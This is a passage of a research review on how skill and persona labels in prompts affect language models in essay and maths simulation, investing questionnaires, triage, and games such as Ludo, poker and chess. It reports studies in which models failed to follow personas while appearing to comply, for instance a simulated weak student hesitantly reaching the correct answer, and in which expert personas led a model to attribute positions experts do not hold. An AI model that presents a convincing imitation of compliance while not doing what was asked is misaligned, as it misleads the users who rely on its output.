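In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) asked models to write school essays that would earn a given set of scores for qualities such as content, organisation and word choice. They had real essays by American pupils in grades 7 to 10 for comparison, and used an automatic scorer to check whether each new essay earned the intended scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 consistently matched the intended score better for content than for form. With its best prompt, Claude's average agreement with the target was 0.695 on content and 0.458 on form, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

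The table compares essays at the low end of the scale. The last two columns are models that the researchers trained on real essays.

| Low-scoring essays | Real pupils | Claude Sonnet 4.6, prompted | Trained on essays | Trained on essays, then rewarded for matching scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation errors per 100 words | 0.65 | 12.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Spelling errors per 100 words | 4.22 | 6.31 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
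| Grammar errors per 100 words | 1.04 | 1.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| Clauses per sentence | 3.15 | 1.52 | 3.51 | 3.45 |

Claude made 19 times as many capitalisation errors as the real pupils and wrote half as many clauses per sentence. Weak writers in this collection string clauses together in long sentences, but Claude wrote short, simple sentences and added spelling mistakes. A teacher who practised on this caricature of bad writing would learn to correct capital letters rather than overlong sentences.

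### Which remedies help

Adding examples to the prompt is the easiest remedy, but the results are mixed. In the maths study, one sample answer made the weak student less accurate, as intended, on two of the seven models, but more accurate on four. In the essay study, five examples improved agreement with the target scores for both Claude and GPT-5.4, under both kinds of scoring guidance. With the more detailed guidance, GPT-5.4's average agreement rose from 0.323 to 0.422. Real pupils wrote the essay examples, while a model wrote the maths example and the researchers lightly edited it. That difference may matter, but the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure.

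Self-revision produced the largest drops in accuracy, in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-3.5-turbo and o1. It makes errors more frequent, but there is no evidence that it makes them more realistic. A model that rereads its answer and checks whether it looks weak enough may well add an obvious mistake like the one in the Julie answer.

In the essay study, training on real novices' work helped much more than prompting. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached an agreement of 0.153 with its best prompt. After training on essays paired with their scores, it reached 0.501 on the same test essays and averaged 0.474 over five splits of the data. Do and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several essays for each target score and training favours those whose scores come closest. This raised the average to 0.618, above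 the 0.577 that the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached with prompting on one split.

The same automatic scorer supplied the reward and the final marks, so the gain might have been specific to that scorer. The researchers checked with a scorer of a different design and still found a clear gain, from 0.479 to 0.598. But as the table shows, the trained models' weak essays had realistic sentences and almost no mistakes. Rewarding the right score evidently didn't teach the model to make a weak writer's spelling mistakes. Prompting also beat both kinds of training on the writing task with the fewest and longest essays, so training needs plenty of real essays.

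*HACHIMI-II* replaces role-play with prediction. A separate model estimates what the student knows at each step, and the language model predicts what that student will do next. The language model's knowledge helps here, because predicting where a student will go wrong requires knowing the correct steps. On three collections of real students' answers, the spread of accuracy among the simulated students was 2.4 to 8.4 times closer to the real spread than the best competing method's was. A fall from 99% to 27% involves no such comparison with real students.

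The last option is a base model, which has been pretrained but not post-trained. Kang and colleagues had base models and their post-trained versions continue real conversations in place of the human. On a scale where 1 means statistically indistinguishable from human messages, base models scored 0.95 to 0.97, and the post-trained versions scored much lower. In one conversation, the simulated user had a private list of wishes for a trip, and the other speaker asked how they were. The human and both models replied that they were fine, but the post-trained model also immediately brought up outdoor seating. A simulated novice could easily announce its inexperience unprompted in the same way.

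Base models sometimes go off topic, so the researchers also had a base model propose several replies and a post-trained model pick one without editing it. This kept nearly all of the variety. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) instead trained models on messages from real users, and these models simulated users better than prompted assistants such as GPT-4o did. It also found that a stronger assistant can be a worse starting point for this training. An 8-billion-parameter assistant predicted users' messages less well than a 1-billion-parameter one after both were trained the same way.

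None of this shows that a base model can play a novice. It is easier for a model to sound like a person than to lack the knowledge that person lacks, and Kang and colleagues say that base models also struggle to "unknow" what they have read. They do produce many typical human errors and faulty methods, though usually less often than people do. The researchers are still exploring a possible fix, in which the second model estimates how likely the person is to know a fact and makes the base model try again without it in the right share of cases. A model trained only on chess games can play at many skill levels, which is somewhat encouraging. But a chess player's strength shows in every move of a game record, while most web pages reveal little about what their writers didn't know.

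### When the failure is welcome

An assistant's inability to play a novice may be a good thing. Someone who writes "You are a novice shopkeeper" and then asks for as much profit as possible has given two conflicting instructions, and a model that orders 225 is following the one about profit. People also use personas to set a tone. A model playing a friendly trainee should still get the dose right when it answers medical questions. Do and colleagues accept that a strong habit of fluent, correct writing benefits most tasks and becomes a problem only in simulation. Kang and colleagues go further and argue that assisting people and simulating them are different jobs that call for different models.

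This reply is convincing for a short label, whose purpose the model has to guess, but much less so for the maths study, where the prompt described the weak student in detail and explicitly asked for mistakes. A wrong answer about Julie's CDs would harm nobody, and a model that gives the right answer has disobeyed its user. The hesitant voice makes this worse because the model appears to be playing the student successfully. A teacher who practises on Raphael and hears him hesitantly reach the answer of 295 apples may conclude that her explanation worked. If an assistant can't play a weak student, it would help her more by telling her.

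## Risk and medical judgement under skill labels

Choices about risk often have no single right answer, so a skill label might change them more easily than it changes exam answers. Triage (sorting patients by how urgently they need care) falls between the two, because researchers can mark it against reference answers, but doctors differ in how readily they send someone to hospital.

### Three levels of investing experience

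Cho, Bae and Kim (2026) ran the clearest test with three ordered levels, in *Investor risk profiles of large language models*. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B the *Investor profile questionnaire*, which the US broker Charles Schwab uses to match customers with portfolios. All three models date from 2024 and have long since been replaced. Two of the questionnaire's seven questions are about how long the money will stay invested, and the other five produce a risk score. The researchers asked the questions one at a time within a conversation and ran the whole questionnaire 100 times for each prompt.

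The default prompt began "Suppose you are an individual investor." To set three levels of experience, the researchers replaced this sentence with "Suppose you are an individual with no investing experience", or with "some" or "professional" investing experience. These labels describe experience rather than skill, and "professional" also suggests a job, but the order of the levels is clear. The table shows the mean risk scores, where a higher score means more willingness to take risks.

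| Model | Default | No experience | Some experience | Professional experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.68 | 9.64 | 24.73 | 26.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 20.00 | 9.00 | 20.00 | 26.04 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.68 | 5.15 | 23.24 | 24.09 |

All three models produced the expected order, but the steps were uneven. The step from no experience to some experience accounts for 88% of GPT-4o's total rise, 65% of Gemini's and 96% of Llama's. Llama's most common score fell slightly between some and professional experience, from 24 to 23. A test with only a novice and an expert prompt would have found a large effect of expertise, but would not have shown that nearly all of it came from the words "no investing experience" for GPT-4o and Llama.

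The default scores are closest to those for the middle level, some experience. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the two are practically identical, while Llama's default is only slightly closer to some experience than to professional experience. The default prompt already assigns the role of an "individual investor", who presumably has some experience of investing. The study had no condition without a persona, so these scores don't show that the models have middling judgement when nobody assigns them a role.

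### How much of the score repeats the label

Two of the five risk questions, on how much the investor knows and which investments they have owned, are restating questions. The table gives the points from Charles Schwab's 2021 form, but Cho and colleagues used the 2024 version, which may differ in detail.

| Question | Points for each answer | Restates the label? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of investments | None 1, limited 3, good 7, extensive 10 | Yes |
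| Investments owned now or before | Bonds 3, stocks 6, international funds 8 | Yes |
| Willingness to take risks | Below average 0, average 4, above average 8 | No |
| Reaction to a 25% loss | Sell all 0, sell some 2, do nothing 5, buy more 8 | No |
| Most acceptable investment plan | From 0 for the safest to 10 for the riskiest | No |

The two restating questions give 1 point to someone who knows nothing and has owned none of these investments, and 18 to someone who has extensive knowledge and has owned international funds. These questions alone could raise the score by 17 points, almost exactly the difference between no experience and professional experience for GPT-4o (17.1) and Gemini (17.0).

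The restating questions can't explain all of Llama's result. Its score rose by 18.1 points from no experience to some experience, and a person with some experience would be unlikely to claim extensive knowledge. If Llama chose "good" knowledge and international funds, the restating questions added 14 points and the other three questions added about 4.

Cho and colleagues tested whether the answers to each question differed among the three levels, though they don't report the average score for each question. GPT-4o's and Llama's answers differed on all three decision questions. For Gemini, the label affected the stated willingness to take risks and the reaction to a loss, but the model chose the same plan in every run, whether it was playing a complete beginner or a professional. The choice of plan is the question closest to a real investment decision. The safest plan returns 2.6% a year on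 average and loses 5.1% in a bad year, while the riskiest returns 7.2% and loses 25.8%.

The labels therefore affected more than the restated facts in all three models, but it isn't clear by how much. The tests don't give the size or direction of a change, and when 100 runs give nearly identical answers, a shift of one option is enough to produce a tiny p-value. The order of the questions may also have enlarged the effect, because the question about knowledge comes first among the five. A model playing a beginner has already written that it knows nothing about investing before it says how much risk it would take. Asking each decision question in a new conversation would remove this influence.

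None of this is a fault in a broker's questionnaire, since a broker has good reason to suggest a safer portfolio to someone who knows little. Cho and colleagues also had a different aim, to test whether a model adjusts an investor's profile to the person described, and their results show that it does.

### Choices with feedback

A prompt that names an attitude to risk changes questionnaire scores even more. In the same study, GPT-4o scored 11.42 as a "risk-averse" individual and 38.96 as a "risk-seeking" one. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) reports a similar effect with a different questionnaire of 13 items. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 25.64 with a neutral prompt, 14.69 with a cautious one and 42.15 with an aggressive one.

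GPT-4o's choices in games changed much less. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, compared five models with 360 people on three tasks from psychology, each with feedback after every choice:

- In the Iowa Gambling Task, the player draws from four decks for 80 rounds. Two decks pay more at once but lose in the long run, and the player has to discover which.
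- In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten boxes, some red and some blue. The player sees how many there are of each, picks a colour and bets between 5% and 95% of the current score.
- In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, the player matches cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning.

The researchers repeated the tasks with GPT-4o under many variations to check that their findings didn't depend on the wording. Some variations gave the model a persona with an age, a gender, an ethnicity or an attitude to risk. The decision patterns stayed qualitatively the same. GPT-4o still preferred the good deck with rarer penalties and still chose the more common colour of box. It also still bet about the same share of its score whether the odds were 6 to 4 or 9 to 1, whereas human players raised their bets as the odds improved.

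Cho and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4o, so a difference between models doesn't explain the contrast. One likely reason for it is that the goal in the games is to win points, and in most rounds one choice is clearly better for that. A risk-averse player and a risk-seeking player should both avoid the losing decks. The questionnaire has no such goal, so the model has only the persona to guide its answers.

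Bet size is a fairer test of the persona because attitude to risk can affect it more. Betting 95% every time gives the highest expected score, but GPT-4o generally bet less than half, so a risk-seeking persona could easily have bet more. The published check mainly tests whether bets change with the odds, and a risk-averse persona could bet less in every round and still show the same flat pattern. The researchers ran each variation only ten times and included no skill labels. The result is a reason to doubt that questionnaire scores carry over to choices, but it doesn't show that a novice label would leave betting unchanged.

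### Judgement or a description of the character

When a model playing a beginner answers that it would sell everything after a 25% loss, it may be describing how beginners behave. It might not sell if it were managing the beginner's account.

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, found a wide gap between the personality traits models report and how they behave. Telling models to be agreeable strongly raised their agreeableness scores on a questionnaire but had no detectable effect on how often they gave in to a user who disagreed with them.

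*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same team, used questions about specific intentions, such as whether the model meant to turn over cards carefully in an upcoming game. It tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on four tasks. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, stated intentions predicted behaviour on most tasks about as well as they do in people. When they were in separate conversations, the link disappeared in nine of the 11 models. This supports the worry about question order in the investor study, since an earlier answer can shape a later choice.

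The researchers then gave the models 30 different personas. The personas made the models' descriptions of themselves more consistent from one conversation to the next, but didn't restore the link between those descriptions and behaviour in any of the nine models. The evidence on risk itself is weaker, because there was little link for a persona to restore. In the card game, where each extra card can bring a gain or a large loss, the correlation between intention and behaviour was only 0.22 even within one conversation and 0.12 across two, a difference that could be chance.

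There is also good evidence that questionnaires can measure a real tendency in a model. *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs* (Fish, Sosa and Murthy, 2026) tested 54 models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and kept the 29 that answered capably and consistently enough. The models filled in surveys about risk, chose between lotteries and sure payments, and gave advice on 508 dilemmas people had written, such as whether to pay for training in a new career. Models with riskier survey answers also gave riskier advice. For example, when asked to rate from 1 to 7 how likely they were to take a skydiving class, Grok 4.20 chose 6 and GPT-5.6 Terra chose 3. In a separate comparison of the two models' advice, raters were about four times as likely to call Grok's riskier.

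The models' lottery choices did not predict their advice. With prizes of $10, models often treated the choice as a maths problem and picked the option with the higher expected value. Clear differences between models appeared only when the prizes reached about $1,000. A tester who uses small gambles instead of a questionnaire may therefore find no effect of a novice label simply because the model is calculating expected value.

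Fish and colleagues studied models without assigned personas. The differences between Grok and GPT presumably come from training, which shapes both survey answers and advice. A sentence in a prompt, however, may affect only the answers that describe the character. The missing experiment for skill labels would combine these designs by having a model with each label fill in the survey in one conversation and advise on real dilemmas in another.

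### Emergency roles in triage

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested five models adapted for medicine on triage decisions, which researchers can grade. The models were MedGemma-27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1, with 7, 8, 70 and 72 billion parameters. The cases came from 1,466 emergency patients with a suspected stroke or mini-stroke and from 201 descriptions of routine complaints. For each case, the model had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, seek routine care or seek emergency care.

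The researchers used one-sentence system prompts to give the model the persona of an emergency department physician or nurse. They compared these personas with "helpful assistant" and with no persona, and also tried a bold and a cautious version of the physician.

On the emergency cases, the medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points and lowered calibration error by a similar amount. On the routine cases, which the paper calls primary care, the same roles lowered accuracy by about 10 points and worsened calibration. Such a role could therefore help or hurt a clinic depending on its mix of patients, and a single accuracy figure for all cases would hide the loss on routine ones.

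Models could produce these results without better medical judgement. The medical roles also made the models choose emergency care more often, by up to 21 percentage points in the smallest model. As an invented example, suppose a language model sends 50% of stroke patients and 7% of routine patients to emergency care, and a label raises these shares to 70% and 17%. If every stroke patient needs emergency care and no routine patient does, accuracy rises by 20 points in the first group and falls by 10 in the second. In the standard statistical model of such decisions, a lower threshold for choosing emergency care is enough to produce both changes, even if the language model is no better at telling the two groups apart.

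The roles may have caused such a shift, because they name an emergency department and one of the three answers is emergency care. A family doctor role would have helped test this. If it helped on routine cases and hurt on emergencies, the setting named in the role would matter more than medical expertise. The researchers list the absence of primary care physicians and specialists as a limitation.

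Describing the physician as bold or cautious had no consistent effect. In the 72-billion-parameter model, the cautious physician chose emergency care in 72% of cases and the bold one in 69%. In MedGemma, the cautious physician chose it in 85% of cases and the bold one in 87%. This is perhaps partly because "cautious" is ambiguous. A cautious doctor might send more patients to hospital to be safe, or might hesitate to raise an alarm without good evidence. A tester who wants fewer missed emergencies would do better to ask the model directly to avoid missing them.

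### What the clinicians' ratings add

The second task used 466 patient questions designed to elicit unsafe advice, such as a confident diagnosis without an examination. The questions have no answer key, so GPT-5 and the two largest HuatuoGPT models ranked the replies. On average, they ranked the medical roles as safer, more helpful and more accurate than the controls. There were exceptions, however. On questions that invited unlicensed medical practice, the 70-billion-parameter model's replies ranked as safer and more helpful without a persona than with the physician role. The judges also agreed poorly on individual cases, and the HuatuoGPT judges were ranking their own replies.

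Three clinicians then compared pairs of replies without knowing which persona had produced them. Two were physicians with more than ten years' experience, one had recently graduated, and all three co-wrote the paper. Where they were at least 50% confident, they preferred the medical role's reply 77.5% of the time for safety and 59.2% for the reasoning behind triage decisions. They agreed moderately about safety, but this agreement was measured on only 16 replies. They reported low confidence in 95.9% of their judgements of reasoning.

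The ratings provide some independent evidence that medical roles produce safer-looking advice. Abdullahi and colleagues also take them as support for the AI judges, which is less convincing. For each task, they chose 25 pairs in which all three AI judges preferred the medical role and 25 in which all three preferred the control. Clinicians who always agreed with the judges would have chosen the medical role in half of the pairs, not 77.5%. Unless the clinicians' confident ratings came mostly from pairs in which the judges preferred the medical role, they must often have preferred that role when the judges preferred the control.

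In triage, experienced doctors could hardly tell which explanation was better, even though the roles had changed accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Reading a model's explanation therefore seems to be a poor way to find out whether a label has improved its decisions.

### Profession and seniority

Nurses and physicians have different training and responsibilities, so a nurse with 20 years' experience is not a novice physician. The medical persona study therefore tested professions and manners, but not levels of skill within a profession. Most other medical studies have the same limitation.

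*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) changed the role from "physician" to "oncologist" for questions from cancer patients, and the treatment recommendations stayed largely the same. The two roles differ in specialism, but both are fully qualified. A systematic review, *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making*, cites a test in which seven models applied a guideline on when dental patients need antibiotics to prevent a heart infection. A short expert persona raised accuracy across the seven models from 83.6% to 90.0%. This is a larger gain than plain expert labels usually bring on exam questions, but the test compared the expert persona with no persona and did not include lower skill levels.

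Dani, Prakash and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing a series of skill levels in *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*. They asked eight older models, including GPT-4, to identify where in the brain epileptic seizures began, based on 1,269 seizure descriptions. The roles ranged from medical assistant to neurologist to expert epileptologist, and performance varied by 13.7% with the role. But each step changes the profession or specialism as well as the level of skill. "Epileptologist" also indicates which field of knowledge applies, as the niche labels did on exam questions.

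*AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) varies the seniority of a clinician who suggests an answer to the model, not the seniority of the model itself. The prompt gives the clinician's rank, from medical student to resident to specialist in the field. Wrong answers from a medical student persuaded GPT-4o 2.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 3.5% of the time, while wrong answers from a specialist persuaded them 12.8% and 14.4% of the time. Correct answers from a specialist raised accuracy by 10.1 and 8.8 points, but correct answers from a medical student lowered it by 3.2 and 4.2 points. Both models clearly respond to medical rank, so if a label such as "medical student" didn't change their own decisions, the reason would probably not be that they can't distinguish the ranks.

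A test of seniority in the model's own role could keep the profession and department fixed and change only the rank, for example from "You are a first-year resident in emergency medicine" to "You are a senior physician in emergency medicine". Even then, a higher rate of emergency referrals in the resident role wouldn't necessarily mean worse judgement, because junior doctors have good reason to refer doubtful cases. The tester would need to count missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals separately.

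## Skill labels and stated strategies in games

The rules of a game determine who wins, so a tester can tell whether a label made the model's decisions better or only different. Some games also have a best move that anyone can work out, and some have records of how human beginners and experts played. The prompts in these experiments range from a stated level of knowledge to detailed instructions on how to play. Comparing them gives some idea of how much a prompt must specify before the model's choices follow it.

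### A guessing game

Two players each choose a number from 0 to 100 without seeing the other's choice. The player whose number is closer to two thirds of the average wins. If they choose 30 and 60, the average is 45, two thirds of that is 30, and the player who chose 30 wins.

With two players, the lower number always wins. The average is the midpoint of the two numbers, so two thirds of it is closer to the lower one. A player who chooses 0 therefore never loses, whatever the opponent's skill, and ties only if the opponent also chooses 0.

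The game is harder with a large group. If everyone else averages 50, the best guess is about 33. If everyone else reasons the same way and guesses 33, the best guess is about 22. After k steps of this reasoning, the guess is 50 × (2/3)^k. Researchers use this formula to convert a guess into a number of steps.

*Approximating Human Strategic Reasoning with LLM-Enhanced Recursive Reasoners Leveraging Multi-agent Hypergames* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025) tested whether a stated level of knowledge changes a model's guess in the two-player game. The researchers described the player either as a first-year student who knows no game theory or as a professor who is an expert in it. These descriptions match the participants in an earlier experiment, 132 students and 130 professionals. The researchers reworded the game to make the models less likely to rely on published analyses of it, and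 ran 15 games with each description. The table gives the average guesses. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones have replaced them.

| Player | No description | Student | Professor or professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | – | 35.6 | 27.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 29.7 | 28.9 | 25.2 |
| GPT-4o | 11.2 | 14.0 | 10.5 |

Both models guessed lower as professors than as students, as the humans did, but the differences of 3.7 and 3.5 are less than half the human difference of 7.8. The paper reports no significance test, and with so few games these differences may be due to chance. If they are real, Claude's comes from the professor description, since it guessed about the same as a student as it did with no description, while most of GPT-4o's comes from the student description.

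GPT-4o was also a poor imitation of a student. Its average guess in that role was half that of the human professionals.

It is also unclear whether the professor description improved any model's play. About 10% of the human students and 36% of the professionals chose 0, but no model did, with or without a description. Trencsenyi and colleagues suspect that the models' training data mostly covers games with more than two players, in which 0 is not an obvious choice. GPT-4o's average guess of 10.5 as a professor corresponds to nearly four steps of the reasoning for large groups. In the two-player game, noticing that the lower number always wins takes one step and is enough to choose 0. The description may therefore have led the model to do slightly more reasoning of a kind that doesn't suit this game, without the insight a real expert might have. A future test should report how often each player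 chooses 0 as well as the average guess.

### From personas to playing rules

In *Do Persona-Infused LLMs Affect Performance in a Strategic Reasoning Game?*, Licato, Steinle and Hollis (2025) used a longer game called PERIL, which resembles the board game Risk. Players place armies on a map and attack their neighbours to try to conquer the world. The personas were short descriptions of people, such as a retired intelligence officer or a struggling high school student. GPT-4o mini rated 175,000 descriptions on several traits, including how strategic the person was, and the researchers chose 50 that differed widely.

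The models did not choose individual moves. Before play began, they set weights for a list of rules, such as attacking when one has at least twice as many units as the defender. A program then picked moves at random, with better odds for moves that the weighted rules favoured. The researchers compared two ways of setting the weights:

- In the direct method, the model read the persona and the list of rules and chose the weights itself.
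- In the questionnaire method, the model answered statements in the persona's role, for example about whether it preferred to expand into less contested regions. A fixed formula, which the model did not see, converted the answers into weights.

In each run, the 50 personas played 1,225 two-player games, in 49 rounds of 25. With GPT-4o and the questionnaire, personas rated as more strategic tended to win more. The rank correlation (1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.49 in one run and 0.40 in the other. With the direct method, it was 0.08 and 0.05. In the first questionnaire run, a geopolitical strategist finished first and a young child laughing at a street performer finished last, but a person afraid of throwing things away came fifth.

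The other three models showed broadly the same pattern. Across all four, nine of the 14 correlations were statistically significant with the questionnaire, compared with one of 14 without it. Llama 3 8B was the exception, with only one of its four questionnaire correlations significant.

Licato and colleagues suspect that the questionnaire helps because it applies one interpretation of the persona evenly across all the rules. It may also help by making the model's task easier. To set the weights directly, a model has to work out which rules a strategist would use to win. To answer the questionnaire, it only has to judge whether a strategist would agree with a statement, which is closer to describing a character. The researchers' formula then converts the answers into weights. In that case, the result shows that a model can describe strategists, but not that the persona improved its strategic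 reasoning.

The direct method evidently gave the personas weights that differed enough to make some players reliably stronger than others. The final rankings in its two runs correlated at 0.52, compared with 0.28 in the two questionnaire runs. But the stronger players were not the personas rated as strategic. Every player in the tournament had a persona, so the results can't show whether even the geopolitical strategist played better than the model would have without one.

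### Backgrounds in a crisis wargame

Military planners use wargames to rehearse crises, and some have considered using language models as players. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with 214 national security experts in 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional confrontation with China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions over two rounds. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams of six players, with backgrounds drawn from a survey of the human players.

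GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions about as often as the humans did, compared with ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. The players' backgrounds made little difference to the results, and even describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths had no significant effect.

This may be partly because a single model wrote the whole team's discussion. The simulated players rarely engaged with one another, and Lamparth and colleagues describe the result as "farcical harmony". A pacifist who would refuse to fire when deciding alone may go along with such a group. The study is therefore weak evidence about how one model with one label would decide. The researchers also designed the game to have no best action, so the study can't show whether an experienced player would decide better than a novice.

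The later results from PERIL suggest one way to make the advisers' backgrounds matter more. A tester could ask each simulated adviser separately about specific actions, such as firing on a ship, and then combine the answers into a team decision. If the pacifist and the sociopath still gave the same answers, the group discussion could not be the reason their backgrounds made no difference.

### When "play safely" means more captures

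A persona can also describe a way of playing, so the model doesn't have to infer one from a job or background. Jain and Kumar (2026) tested this in *LUDOBENCH* with Ludo, a board game in which each player races four pieces home by rolling a die. A piece that lands on an opponent's piece captures it and sends it back to the start, except on safe squares.

The researchers built 480 board positions and asked six models for a single move in each. They then repeated the test with four personas. The aggressive player prioritizes captures, the safe player safe squares, and the greedy player getting home, while the unforgiving player retaliates after being captured. All four are strategy framing because none specifies a skill level.

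In one group of 40 positions, the model could either capture an opponent's piece or move to a safe square. The table shows how often it captured, counting only legal moves.

| Model | No persona | Aggressive | Safe | Greedy | Unforgiving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 66% | 84% | 88% | 75% | 72% |
| Qwen-Plus | 42% | 15% | 40% | 53% | 15% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 71% | 63% | 80% | 39% |
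| DeepSeek-Chat | 10% | 20% | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 29% | 19% | 9% | 21% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 34% | 14% | 11% | 17% | 17% |

Claude captured more often when prompted to play safely than when prompted to attack. Jain and Kumar attribute this to an unpredictable interaction between the instruction and the model's existing habits. A simpler possible explanation is that adding a persona of any kind causes much of the change. In the table, all four personas raised Claude's capture rate, and all four, including the one that explicitly called for captures, lowered the rates of Llama 4 Scout and Gemma. The study did not test this explanation with an irrelevant persona or a neutral paragraph of the same length.

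Chance may also have contributed to the rise from 66% to 88%, which amounts to about nine positions and is the most striking of many comparisons. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero and report no confidence intervals.

The capture rate also does not measure how well Claude played. A program that searches ahead through possible moves and dice rolls captured in 98% of these positions, so Claude came closer to the program's choices by doing the opposite of what the prompt asked. Scoring only move quality would have made the safe persona look successful.

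Jain and Kumar found that most of the instructions had weak effects. They thought the greedy persona had the strongest effects, probably because it names a concrete goal, but the detailed results give this little support. In another group of positions, the model had to choose between capturing a piece and bringing one of its own home. The greedy prompt ranks bringing a piece home above capturing, but only Qwen-Plus did so more often with it, in 88% of positions instead of 80%. Three models never brought a piece home.

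The aggressive persona, whose prompt also names a concrete action, produced the largest change in those positions, raising Qwen-Plus's capture rate from 20% to 93%. But when the alternative to capturing was a safe square, the same prompt lowered the model's capture rate from 42% to 15%. A model may not pursue a goal or an action consistently across positions, even when the prompt names it clearly.

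### Rules for the decision at hand

More detailed help has produced much larger improvements in poker. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) tested recent models at two-player Texas hold'em with no limit on bets, against GTOWizard, a program that plays close to the mathematically optimal strategy. The table shows how much each player lost per 100 hands, in big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets).

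| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 ± 2.5 | 5.7 ± 2.1 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 4.4 | 8.0 ± 2.9 | 61% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 | 8.7 ± 6.4 | 49% |
| PokerSkill's rules without a language model | – | 13.2 ± 1.9 | – |

Experienced players wrote the rules, which cover about 60 betting situations and 23 types of hand. Before each decision, a program reads the cards and the betting so far and gives the model only the rules that apply. The program also works out how much more betting the hand can justify and offers a short list of reasonable actions, from which the model picks one.

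The help therefore goes well beyond written advice. With the ordinary prompt, models sometimes misread the cards. Claude Opus 4.6 once held a seven and a four with two more fours on the table, and described its hand as a worthless king and queen. A program that identifies the hand can fix that mistake, but advice about bluffing can't. Li and colleagues didn't test the written rules without the program, so the results don't show how much the rules contributed.

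The last row of the table shows how the rules performed without a language model. The program always took the first action on its list, and it lost as much as GPT-5.5 did with an ordinary prompt. GPT-5.5 and the rules together lost less than half as much as either did alone, so the model's choices among the listed actions must have helped. For Claude Opus 4.7, the margin of error is too wide to say whether it did better than the rules alone.

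The study shows that specific help at each decision can improve play. It doesn't compare that help with a skill label, because none of the prompts described the model as a poker champion or a beginner.

### Files about how experts think

*MIMEO* (Kassis, 2026) included such a comparison, though with engineering and advice tasks instead of games. MIMEO is a tool that collects a named expert's public writing and interviews and condenses them into a file for a model to read. For example, the file on the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy includes the advice to build a system from scratch to understand it. Kassis tested files on four experts with Claude Sonnet 5 and compared them with no persona, a one-line persona and a profile that a model had written from memory.

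On engineering tasks with deliberately planted problems, Claude found 94% to 97% of the problems in every condition. On 16 new scenarios that called for the experts' principles, it scored 94% to 100%. Claude did nearly perfectly without the files, so they had almost no room to improve its decisions. Kassis acknowledges that it is still an open question whether such a file can pass on an expert's judgement.

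The files may have made answers to open requests for advice worse. Four AI models compared answers written with a MIMEO file to answers written without a persona. Two preferred the answer written with the file only 23% and 17% of the time, but the other two preferred it 50% and 61% of the time. Kassis had decided to treat a result as established only if all the judges agreed, so he doesn't count this as a real loss of quality.

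The files did give the model facts. Claude correctly answered all 20 questions about the experts' obscure views when it had the file, and at most 10 without access to the sources. This is as expected, since Kassis wrote the questions from the same material. A simple keyword search of the sources produced 15 to 17 correct answers.

The one-line persona and the profile written from memory led Claude to attribute a wrong position to the expert in one to four of the 20 answers, depending on the persona and the judge. Without a persona, Claude never did this, and it declined to answer when it didn't know. The numbers are small, but all four judges found the same pattern. Naming an expert may therefore make a model more willing to answer without giving it the knowledge to answer correctly.

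The expert's style was also easier to reproduce than the substance. Judges who had to choose from four names matched the MIMEO answers to the right expert 63% to 92% of the time on short, open questions, but only 25% to 31% of the time on detailed engineering tasks, which is about as often as they would by guessing.

### Ratings as prompts in chess

Chess players have ratings, and millions of recorded games show how people at each rating play. In *ChessGPT*, Feng, Luo and colleagues (2023) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on 17.5 million online games, most of them between players rated 1000 to 2000, along with professional games, games played by computers and writing about chess. Each game record began with a header that usually included both players' ratings, so a prompt with a rating resembled the model's training text.

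It isn't clear how much ChessGPT used this information. Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, later gave it the ratings and time limit for a set of fast games and asked it to predict the next move. It matched the human's move in 43% of cases, compared with 41% for a strong chess engine that ignores ratings. ChessGPT may have made little use of the ratings, or it may have been too weak at chess to benefit from them. To find out, a tester would have to change the rating in the prompt while keeping the position the same.

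Siu and Istead's own model, UniMaia, does respond to such changes. It combines a chess engine with a language model that reads the prompt. As the stated rating rose, the probabilities of the most likely moves shifted fairly smoothly toward stronger play. On the fast games, UniMaia predicted 55% of the human moves, compared with 56% for Allie, a model that takes ratings as numbers and can't follow written instructions.

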